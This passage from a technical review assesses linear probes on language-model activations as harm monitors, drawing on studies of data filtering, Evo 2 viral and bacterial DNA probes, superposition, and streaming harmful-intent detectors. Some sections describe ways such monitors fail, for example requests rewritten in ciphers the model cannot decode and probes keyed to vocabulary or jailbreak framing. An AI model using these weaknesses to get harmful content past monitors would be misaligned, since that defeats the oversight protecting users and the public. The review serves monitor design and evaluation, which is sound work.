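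Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description length is necessary once the test set is clean. In a standard approximation, the description length of a simple model with p parameters is about (p/2) log n for n examples, whichever backbone supplies the activations. But the approximation assumes a large n, so a developer with 50 fraud labels cannot rely on it, and such a developer cares a great deal about how quickly a probe learns.

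### Confounds that pass a random-label test

A probe can also learn a real pattern other than the one it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, has separate representations for different types of reasoning. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation of some observations). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out problems. The result was also significant in a test with 5,000 random permutations of the labels (p < 0.0002).

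However, each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark. A probe that distinguished the benchmarks by their wording would have classified every example correctly without detecting anything about reasoning. Shuffling the labels cannot reveal this, because it breaks their link with the benchmarks as well as their link with reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict the activations from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

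This conclusion goes too far, because benchmark identity and type of reasoning are the same variable in this dataset. Subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts gives the three groups nearly the same average activation, so a linear probe can barely distinguish them. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen represented the types of reasoning perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal, and propose subtracting only the effects of option count and response length in future work. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options cannot fully explain its accuracy, though vocabulary and subject matter could. The experiment therefore does not establish whether Qwen represents types of reasoning, but it shows that a perfect probe score is not evidence that it does.

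The same problem would arise if a developer took all the fraudulent messages from a police archive and all the honest ones from a company's inbox. The developer would need to collect both kinds from each source, because no calculation on the activations can separate fraud from source when the two always occur together.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to keep such clues out of their datasets. For each of four abstract concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy), they had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts modelled on the same sentences from old books, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah only needs her followers to see something. Each concept had about 8,000 to 15,000 examples. They probed seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

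As a control, they randomised either the labels or the input tokens in the training data and then tested the probes on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer of every model. They took this to show that the probes had not learned the concepts on their own. But a probe trained on random labels should not be expected to predict the real ones, whether or not the backbone represents the concept. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the same random labels recur in the test set, so a probe that memorises well gets a high score. Here memorisation cannot raise the score, so the control provides little evidence about the probe's capacity to learn a concept from real labels.

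Two other results from the study are more informative. When the researchers compressed the activations of Llama-3-8B's last layer from 4,096 numbers to 40, the probe's accuracy for ambition fell only from 92% to 84%, so it did not need thousands of adjustable weights. But a probe on the average of the model's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 87%, so the words alone are enough to classify most of these short texts correctly.

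The researchers also ran the probes on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences contained the concept. Scores from the most recent word's activations rose and fell with the concept, while scores from a running average of all activations so far did not. The researchers concluded that the model's processing matters in longer texts. But a running average would dilute any single sentence, so the comparison doesn't show whether the words in the latest sentence would have been enough to track the concept.

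### Decoding compared with answering and steering

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) combined several of these controls in one experiment. The researchers gave eight language models technical drawings as text, listing lines, circles and other shapes with their coordinates. One probe classified the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. Another classified the whole drawing as having too few constraints, the right number or too many. The researchers also trained probes on a randomly initialised copy of each model. They scored results by macro-F1, the average across classes of a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Chance is 0.125 for relations and 0.333 for whole drawings.

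For relations, the trained models scored between 0.678 and 0.720, and the random copies between 0.475 and 0.546. For whole drawings, the trained models scored between 0.718 and 0.739, and the random copies between 0.676 and 0.690. The probes for whole drawings scored higher than those for relations, but they scored almost as high when the backbone was untrained.

A test with shuffled labels would not have revealed this. The relation probes scored 0.558 to 0.597 higher than probes trained on shuffled labels, so the shuffled-label probes scored about 0.12. Even the random copies scored far higher.

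The coordinates alone determine much of the answer. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored about 0.70 on both tasks from the raw coordinates, but a linear classifier with the same input scored only 0.372 for relations. Pretraining had therefore made information already in the text easier for a linear probe to use, as the theory allows.

Liang and colleagues then asked the models to name the relations. On the same pairs of shapes, the models scored 0.028 to 0.344, while the probes scored 0.683 to 0.725. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for this kind of bias toward particular answers raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still far below the probes' scores.

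They also intervened on the activations of three models. In one experiment they added noise to the input for one shape and kept the cases in which this changed the probe's prediction. Restoring that shape's clean activations at layer 4 brought back the original prediction in 75% to 84% of these cases. This shows that the activations affect the probe, but not that they affect the model's answer. In another experiment they tried to steer the answer from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Even at full strength, this switched the answer to "parallel" in at most 7.0% of cases. Adding random directions of the same size switched it in up to 8.2%.

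Finally, they fine-tuned the three models on 400 labelled pairs by adding small trainable matrices to their layers. The models' own scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. With the same 400 labels, probes on the frozen models scored 0.611–0.627, while the decision trees reached at most 0.484, so the pretrained activations were useful when labels were scarce. The success of fine-tuning doesn't prove that the models already represented the relations but didn't use them in their scores, because the new matrices may also have changed the representations.

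A monitor only has to find the information, so a probe can still be used as one despite the poor answers and failed steering. But these results are evidence against describing the probe's output as what the model thinks.

### Controls for a harm probe

Before concluding that the backbone detects the lending fraud, a developer should train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the backbone, using the same labelled messages. Ideally, the developer would repeat this with several random initialisations, since Liang and colleagues used only one per model and could not measure how much the result depended on the initialisation. The developer should also compare the probes at several training set sizes, because a probe on an untrained network can do as well as one on a trained network when it has enough labels to memorise. If the probe on the trained backbone consistently does better, pretraining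 contributed something.

That contribution may still be a feature for urgency or for the style of a particular archive. The trained backbone's lead over the untrained network should therefore hold on a test set that shares no message templates with the training data, and in which frauds and honest messages come from the same sources and are equally often urgent. This test set should include the polite version of the lending scam and hurried messages from real banks. If the lead disappears, the probe was probably detecting urgency or the source. If it remains, it is reasonable to credit the backbone with features that help identify the fraud, though a classifier trained on the text alone is a stronger baseline than an untrained network.

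Random labels are more useful for choosing the probe than for judging the backbone. The developer can give each scam template a random label and check how well the probe assigns these labels to new messages written from the same templates. If a multilayer probe does this almost as well as it detects fraud, a smaller probe would be a better choice. High selectivity alone should not count as evidence that the backbone represents fraud, because a probe that detects only urgency could also be highly selective.

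Even a probe that passes all these tests may depend on what the backbone learned from descriptions of similar frauds in its training data. Comparing the backbone with an untrained copy cannot show whether those descriptions were necessary, because the copy has not been trained on ordinary language either.

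## Models trained without the harmful material

Researchers can test whether a probe depends on harmful material in the backbone's pretraining data, the text a model learns to predict in its first stage of training. They remove the material, train a model on the rest, and then probe it. If the probe works as well as one on an unfiltered model, it did not depend on that material. If it does much worse, the unfiltered backbone learned something from the material that the probe's labels could not replace.

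Researchers must train a separate model on each version of the data, so these experiments are expensive and use models that are small by current standards. Some also remove a harmless subject, such as medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

### Toxic text

Developers have long removed insults, threats and obscenities from training data so that their models produce fewer of them. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured the other effects of this filtering in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered versions of two large text collections. They used a classifier, the Perspective API, to score each document's toxicity from 0 to 1. Removing documents that scored above 0.95 left 98% of C4, a collection of web pages, and removing those above 0.3 left 61%.

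They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it on three labelled datasets. Models trained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. The model trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, was the best at identifying toxic text on every dataset. A shortage of data does not explain this pattern, because a filter against low-quality text improved toxicity identification even when it removed more than half of the documents.

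Leaving out whole sources lowered scores modestly. Books were among the most toxic sources in the second collection, the Pile, and made up about 7% of it. Training without them lowered the score from 90.7 to 89.9 on one test and from 84.1 to 82.6 on the hardest. Books contain much besides toxic language, so even this small loss may have causes other than the missing toxic language.

These results come from fine-tuning, which changes the backbone's weights, rather than from probes on a frozen model. Fine-tuning on labels can do more than a linear probe to add a distinction the model lacks. The filtered models still did worse, so the labels did not fully make up for the missing text.

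The study also has a result relevant to harms newer than the backbone. Longpre and colleagues pretrained four models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on five tasks with dated examples from news, Twitter and science. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the right year. Scores fell faster when the test data was newer than the pretraining data, as test data on the lending fraud would be. In much smaller models, with 20 million parameters, the average loss was under 0.1 points.

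In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added toxic text to clean data. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers kept the amount of C4 constant and trained each version twice from different random starting points.

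They compared the two extremes using 8,960 short texts from ToxiGen, a dataset in which people had judged whether each text was toxic. They recorded the output of every attention head (each layer has several) at the last token of each text. They trained a linear probe for each head on four fifths of the texts and measured its accuracy on the rest. The model with 25% forum text had the higher average accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18. The paper doesn't state a unit, but these must be percentage points, because accuracies expressed as fractions can't differ by more than 1.

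The gap is therefore about one point. Probes were about equally accurate on the model trained without any 4chan text and the model trained with a lot of it, so most of their accuracy did not depend on the forum. Some of the gap may also come from the amount of training data. The C4 portion stayed constant, so the version with the most forum text was trained on 25.7 billion tokens and the version with none on 20.1 billion.

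The model with forum text had more heads with unusually accurate probes, a difference the average does not show. This matters because a monitor would use only the best heads. The researchers also trained probes on each layer's full activations, took the most accurate probe, and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to its direction. They counted about 11 toxic items for the model with forum text and about 6 for the C4-only model. Those 6 included words such as "hate" and "fool", so the direction in the C4-only model was not arbitrary.

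The forum text made a much bigger difference to steering, in which researchers push activations along a direction while the model writes. On ToxiGen prompts without steering, the C4-only model scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity and a model trained with 10% forum text scored 49.5. Strong steering lowered the C4-only model's score to 19.8, but weak steering was enough to lower the other model's to 16.3, and it did less damage to that model's predictions of ordinary text. Li and colleagues attribute this to the toxicity direction overlapping less with other features when the training data includes forum text. In a toy model they built, rare features overlapped more with others. The extra data would help a developer who wants to suppress toxicity much more than one who only wants to detect it.

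### Medicine

A toxicity filter removes hostile sentences but leaves most of their words in the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed an entire subject, medicine. It was a stand-in for weapons-related knowledge, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. The filter targeted topics including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but was meant to spare neighbouring ones such as biochemistry, psychology and public health.

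They filtered the data in three ways:

- Document filtering dropped every page that a classifier labelled as medical.
- Loss masking kept the pages but did not train the model to predict their medical tokens, though the model still read those tokens as context for others.
- Token removal also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model did not read it at all.

Document filtering let many medical words through. The classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% contained at least one medical token. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the researchers asked the loss-masked model how adults get botulism, its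 answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Probes could still recognise medical text from the activations of filtered models that could barely answer medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on about two million labelled tokens to separate medical tokens from others, and chose the best layer in each model. Probes on the filtered models were only marginally worse than probes on the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew.

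The researchers also trained probes to make a finer distinction, between neurology papers and infectious disease papers from medRxiv, an archive of medical preprints. They ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters. Probes on all the models separated either subject from non-medical text about equally well, but probes on the token-filtered models were substantially worse at telling the two subjects apart than probes on the unfiltered model or the document-filtered one.

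Rathi and Radford suggest that the probes had learned to separate tokens the model had trained on from tokens it had not. All of medicine falls in the second group, so this difference lets a probe find medical text but not tell one branch of medicine from another. Their account would also explain why toxicity is harder to recognise after filtering. A model whose training data was filtered for toxicity has still trained on the individual words, just not in toxic sentences, so a probe cannot rely on unfamiliar tokens.

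One possible mechanism is that pretraining adjusts the input vector of every token the model reads. If a token never appears, its vector stays close to its random starting point, apart from some general shrinkage, and the layers above never adapt to it. A single direction might separate adapted from unadapted vectors. This mechanism fits token removal better than loss masking, because loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the context, so training still adjusts their vectors.

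The probes could also have learned a list of medical words from two million labels, as probes on untrained networks do. Training probes on a randomly initialised copy of the backbone would help to test this. But word lists do not easily explain the second result, because neurology and infectious disease have quite different vocabularies. A probe that had memorised words should have separated them too, unless it had far fewer labels. A simple word-counting classifier would probably do well on the same papers. The information was in the text, but the filtered backbone seems to have made it harder to extract.

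The failure may not occur in larger models. The gap on the easier task narrowed with scale, and the gap on the harder one might too, since a large model could learn about nerves from biology and about epidemics from public health. The better result with document filtering also suggests that scattered mentions of a subject are enough for a model to learn some of the distinctions within it.

To test whether a filtered model can learn to refuse medical questions, the researchers then fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions but answer ordinary requests. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalised poorly and refused ordinary requests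 almost as often as health questions.

Refusal training needs the same coarse distinction as the medical probe, and a lack of medical knowledge sometimes even helped. That lack would not help a developer who wanted the model to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering does not allow such fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

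### Missing knowledge and missing tendencies

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose a different reason why filters affect toxicity and science differently. They removed text related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

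Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject without harming their general abilities. One test compared the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer without showing it the alternatives, and the filtered models scored at about chance. This test was more reliable than ordinary multiple choice, because always picking the longest answer got 46% of the four-option questions right on the original benchmark. The filtered models also resisted attacks that fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject.

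Filters against toxic or generally harmful text have not given models this kind of resistance. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because filters can remove knowledge more easily than propensities. A scientific fact is precise and occurs in only a few documents, so a filter can remove it. A propensity, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests, does not require precise knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text. For example, a model that never read a 4chan thread could still learn from novels and news reports how people insult each other.

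This would explain why Li and colleagues found only a one-point gap, but not why probes could still recognise medicine, which is a body of knowledge. Rathi and Radford's account does explain that. The two ideas are compatible, since a model may lack the facts of a subject while its activations still show that the subject is unfamiliar. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' answers, not their activations, so the distinction remains a hypothesis for probes. They have released the filtered and unfiltered models, so it can be tested.

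Under the hypothesis, a backbone would learn about the deceit, pressure and false authority used in the lending fraud even if a filter removed every known report of fraud, because they occur throughout human writing. But a backbone that predates the identity wallet would have no source for the facts about how the wallet works, what a borrower can do with it and whether banks ever ask for it.

A missing fact matters less if the text supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer these questions, but they answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A developer might therefore put a short explanation of the wallet and the scam before each message, to give the backbone the missing facts. The experiment does not show whether this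 would make the fraud easier for a probe to detect.

### Viral and bacterial DNA

Developers of genome models have used the same kind of filter on DNA. Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token, and its training data covers organisms from across the tree of life. For safety, its developers left out viruses, such as influenza, that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants).

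Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether probes on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 could still predict how deadly an influenza strain is. For each of 369 influenza A strains, they had a measurement of the dose that kills half of a group of mice. They trained a linear probe on 37 strains and tested it on the other 332. At the best layer, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation among strains.

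For comparison, Wei and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model with the same number of layers and the same vector length. Evo 2's best correlation was 77% higher than Llama's, which implies about 0.26 for Llama. They concluded that Evo 2 had likely acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

The comparison suggests that training on other genomes produces more useful features for this task than training on human language, but it doesn't establish that Evo 2 represents virulence. Related strains tend to be similar in both sequence and virulence, and the researchers did not keep whole lineages out of the training set. A probe could therefore have recognised the relatives of deadly strains without any feature for what makes them deadly. The study also reports no probe on an untrained copy of Evo 2, which would be a better control than Llama because Llama differs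 from Evo 2 in architecture, in how it splits up a DNA sequence and in what it learned.

Another experiment in the study makes the stronger conclusion harder to accept. Wei and colleagues restored some of the missing material by fine-tuning Evo 2 on about 94,000 influenza A sequences. Its predictions of influenza sequences improved sharply within 100 steps, but the probe's best correlation rose by only 5%. The backbone may already have contained the information the probe needed. Alternatively, the probe may have relied on general properties of sequences both before and after fine-tuning, and learning to predict influenza sequences may not teach a model which strains kill mice.

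They also tested whether a probe could make a finer distinction, between the effects of individual mutations in viral proteins. They trained it on 5,600 labelled mutations and tested it on more than 148,000. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.159 with the laboratory measurements, about 50% higher than a probe on Llama. The probabilities that Evo 2 itself assigned to the mutated sequences had almost no correlation with the measurements (0.034 on the full set of mutations).

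The study describes the probe's result as comparable to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses. But the probe learned from 400 labelled mutations in each dataset, while ESM 2 had no labels. And because even ESM 2 scored low, the probe's weak result may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to the absence of these viruses from the training data. The study also calls the correlation modest and says the model's current abilities are not readily exploitable.

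Probes on the same model seem to work much better on bacterial DNA, which its developers did not exclude from its training data. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, trained probes to find genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, using 2,229 such genes from chicken-gut and human-skin bacteria. They paired each one with another gene, nearly always from the same genome and of similar length and chemical composition, so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising the species.

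A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.888, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the sequence, reached 0.977. Separate linear probes identified which of five antibiotic classes a resistance gene acts against, with AUROCs from 0.989 to 0.998. The AUROC for bacterial virulence was lower, at 0.833, on species absent from the probe's training data.

The success with drug classes required the kind of fine distinction that token filtering made difficult in Rathi and Radford's models. Bacterial DNA in the training data may explain why the resistance and influenza results differ, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Guntoro and colleagues had thousands of labels, while Wei and colleagues had 37. Resistance often comes from a recognisable gene, whereas the deadliness of a virus depends on its whole genome and its host. Similar resistance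 genes also turn up in many bacteria, so splitting the data by genome does not keep similar genes out of the test set.

The main resistance results do not include an untrained copy of Evo 2, which would be a useful comparison here too. A fairer test of the filter would use the same number of labels for bacterial and viral virulence, and compare Evo 2 with both an untrained copy and a version trained on the missing viruses.

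### Recognising a subject without recognising the harm

None of these experiments removed a concept completely. C4 contains some toxic text even without 4chan, Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and Evo 2's training data included the genomes of animals that influenza infects. The results therefore concern concepts that were scarce in training, and an absent concept could be harder to detect.

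The medical experiment suggests that a probe could learn to detect messages about the identity wallet even if the backbone has no concept of lending fraud. The product's name may be unfamiliar to the backbone, and the surrounding words about phones, banks and identity would place the message in a broad subject area. But honest messages about the wallet would be just as unfamiliar as fraudulent ones, so unfamiliarity would not help the probe tell them apart.

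Such a probe could score very well in an ordinary evaluation. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 messages concern the wallet, and that 20 of these are fraudulent, with no other fraud in the set. A probe that gives every wallet message a score of 1 and every other message a score of 0 detects only whether a message concerns the wallet. Each fraudulent message still outranks 99,000 of the 99,980 harmless ones and ties with the other 980. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 99,490/99,980, or about 0.995. The probe also catches every fraudulent message at a false-alarm rate just under 1%. But 98% of the messages it flags are harmless, and its AUROC on wallet messages alone is 0.5.

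A developer can expose this by testing the probe only on wallet messages, including both honest and fraudulent requests to lend an identity. If the probe does poorly, the developer should add honest wallet messages to the training set and retrain the probe before replacing the backbone, since the training set may have had too few of them.

If the fraudster leaves out the wallet's name, the polite version of the scam may not look unfamiliar. Every token in the request could be common in the pretraining data, and only their combination new. A signal for unfamiliar tokens would then be of little use. As with toxic sentences built from everyday words, the probe would need features for what the sender is asking and why.

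## Harms encoded together with other things

How much entanglement hurts a probe depends on how much the harm's direction overlaps with the directions of other features, such as urgency, banking or refusal by the model. It also depends on whether the training data includes examples where the harm and those features occur separately.

### Why directions overlap

A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to each other. If a model has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) points out that overlapping features interfere only when they occur together, so there is little interference if most features are absent from most texts.

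The Welch bound gives the least overlap that geometry allows. Give each of N features a direction v_i of length 1, so that v_i·v_j is the cosine of the angle between two of them. In M dimensions, the squares of all N² cosines add up to at least N²/M. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, which accounts for N of this total and leaves at least N²/M − N for the other N(N − 1) cosines. Their average square is therefore at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M), and some pair of features must have

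|v_i·v_j| ≥ √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

In a large model the bound is tiny, about 0.016 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Small overlaps can still add up. If a hundred other features are active at once, each with an overlap of 0.016 and a random sign, they typically shift a probe's reading by about 0.16 of a feature's strength. But lack of space doesn't force a harm to lie close to any one harmless feature. If a harm does lie close to one, there must be another cause. For instance, the two may be related in meaning, or the model may have had little reason to separate them.

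Li and colleagues tested what happens to a feature that is rare in the training data, using a toy transformer with four layers and activations of four numbers. The training text came from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols by its own rules. This gave 12 distinct sequences, which the researchers treated as features. They varied how much less data one generator supplied than the others, and trained ten models on each mixture. They used probes to find a direction for each feature and recorded its largest absolute cosine with any other feature's direction.

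For the well-represented features this averaged about 0.8, although 12 directions can fit in four dimensions with no cosine above 0.5, so training evidently doesn't produce the arrangement with the least overlap. The rare features overlapped even more, and their overlap fell toward the average as their share of the data grew. Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity in a model trained on filtered text may likewise share directions with common, unrelated concepts, which would fit their results with 4chan data. The toy model supports the direction of this effect but not its size, because a model with thousands of dimensions has far more room for separate directions.

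### What overlap costs a probe

Suppose fraud has the direction u and urgency the direction v, both of length 1, with a cosine of c between them. The activation is

h = Fu + Gv + noise,

where F is 1 for a fraudulent message, G is 1 for an urgent one, and both are otherwise 0. A probe with the weights u gives a message the score F + cG, plus noise, so urgency raises the score as it did in Klein's example.

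The probe can do better with the weights u − cv, the part of the fraud direction perpendicular to the urgency direction, because urgency then has no effect on the score. This part has length √(1 − c²), which is also the gap between the scores of fraudulent and honest messages when the weights are rescaled to length 1. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction.

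| Cosine c | Gap √(1 − c²) | Frauds caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| 0.43 | 0.90 | 98.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 22% |

Moderate overlap does little damage here. Even at 0.8 the probe can separate the two concepts, although it misses a quarter of the frauds.

However, the probe has to learn these weights from its training data. If every fraudulent message in that data is urgent and every honest one is calm, the two classes differ by u + v, and a probe that uses this difference responds to urgency as much as to fraud, even if c is 0. The training set therefore needs to include calm fraudulent messages and urgent honest ones.

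Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard way to fit a linear classifier, shows how such examples help. Its weights are

w = S⁻¹(μ_fraud − μ_honest),

where each μ is the average activation of a class and S is the covariance within the classes, which records how activations vary among messages with the same label. If half of each class is urgent and the noise is as above, w is proportional to u − 0.86cv, which removes most of the overlap. If urgency never varies within a class, S contains no information about it and LDA corrects nothing.

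Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, compared LDA with the difference between class averages on harmful and harmless prompts. LDA scored only 0.5 to 0.8 points higher in macro-F1, on a scale of 100. So either these prompts contained little variation that LDA can correct, or overlap was a minor problem in this data.

### Probes that react to vocabulary

In biology, researchers and people planning an attack use many of the same words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied streaming probes, which score a conversation token by token as the model writes. One probe wrongly flagged a novelist's request for names for invented diseases because the message contained "Neo-Ebola".

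Missing training examples do not fully explain these errors. The training data for an earlier streaming probe included a substantial amount of harmless material from the field, but false alarms persisted. He et al. partly attribute them to pooling. The earlier probe averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens, and during training it gives most weight to the highest-scoring of these windows, so a single alarming term can decide the outcome.

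Their remedy averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so that a single peak counts for less. It also penalises uneven scores among the suspicious windows, but only in harmless conversations. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations too made detection worse, probably because the evidence of harm can lie in several separate places.

On the biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, but the gain was much larger at low false-alarm rates. Log-space AUROC, which covers false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, rose from 65.35% to 82.15%. The researchers also report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful conversations caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

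The backbone stayed the same, so its activations must already have contained much of the information the older probe failed to use. In that sense, the confusion with vocabulary arose partly in the probe. It is less clear why the new pooling works. A token belongs to 16 consecutive windows, so windows containing the same very high-scoring word could still fill all eight places.

In the chemistry tests, the probe's score depended heavily on the choice of harmless examples. Every test used the same 895 harmful requests. With Llama, the new probe's log-space AUROC was 87.63% against random chats about other subjects, 68.00% against harmless chemistry questions from the same chat collection, and 99.87% against science exam questions. Exam questions contain plenty of technical vocabulary but don't look like user requests, so the probe may have relied on style to tell them apart from the harmful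 requests.

A probe that scores well on one test can therefore fail on another. With Gemma 2, when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, a probe that averaged over all tokens scored higher than the new method's 95.24%. On a set of harmful and permitted biology conversations, the averaging probe scored 26.12% and the new method 73.99%. The harmful examples also differed between the two tests, so subject matter may not explain the whole drop.

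To test the effect of vocabulary more directly, the researchers had a language model put 64 biological terms into innocent contexts such as crossword clues and typo corrections. They kept the 448 prompts that a second model rated clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on this set. The new method's AUROC was higher than the older streaming probe's by only 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 points on Qwen3. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier lost about as much as the probes, so reliance on keywords is not limited to methods that use frozen activations. The new method also did poorly on long expert discussions and on players' questions about how to progress in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

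Probes trained on plain text pick up vocabulary that the backbone recognises, so they have little signal for harmful requests it can't decode. He and colleagues rewrote messages in five ciphers that Llama could not decode, and the probes' AUROC fell to between 57% and 67%. After they fine-tuned Llama to decode the ciphers, the same probes reached 96% to 99% without retraining.

### Explicit and diffuse harms

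A developer may also want one direction to cover many harms. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a single harm direction at each layer, using a mixed collection of harmful and harmless prompts. For each new prompt, they took the last token's activation at every layer and calculated its cosine with that layer's harm direction. A small classifier then used seven summaries of how this cosine changed through the model. One summary is the first layer at which the cosine passes a threshold, and another is the share of steps from one layer to the next at which it rises. These are the averages for some categories in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

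| Category | First layer above threshold | Share of steps that rise |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7.4 | 0.83 |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 0.75 |
| Direct harmful requests | 14.2 | 0.79 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 0.58 |
| Harmless prompts | – | 0.49 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that one direction works well for explicit harms but poorly for diffuse ones such as social stereotypes, which depend more on culture and context. They recommend several directions per layer for these. Stereotypes look more like harmless prompts than the other categories do, but the study doesn't report how often the detector caught each category, and a late rise could still be enough to flag a prompt.

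Some indirect evidence comes from two test sets that the researchers think contain many implicit harms. On these sets, the detector built on OLMo 2 scored 4.3 and 8.4 points below the best guard model, a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that the style of their training prompts may also have caused this gap.

They also did not fit a direction to stereotypes alone. Such a direction might work well, in which case the problem would be treating all harms as one concept. In the lending fraud case, a developer should compare a general harm probe with one trained on fraud before concluding that the backbone does not represent the distinction.

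The harm signal appears about seven layers earlier for jailbreaks than for direct requests, even though a jailbreak disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards and might be expected to take longer to recognise. The direction could therefore be tracking the elaborate role-play and framing typical of jailbreaks rather than harm. Random directions also gave a macro-F1 of 77.2 on Llama, compared with 86.3 for the learned directions, so harmful and harmless prompts in this data differ in ways that are easy to detect without a harm direction.

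### Evidence that networks are less tangled

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, a feature for cars in an image model appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped find this example, now thinks it was ordinary generalisation, because no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons.

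Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

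Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But a neuron that contributes a single concept can still be too ambiguous for a monitor. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so a probe that relied on this neuron could not distinguish password cracking from scripture.

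These findings concern neurons in the MLPs, but most probes read the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. Neurons could also be polysemantic because features lie at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons.

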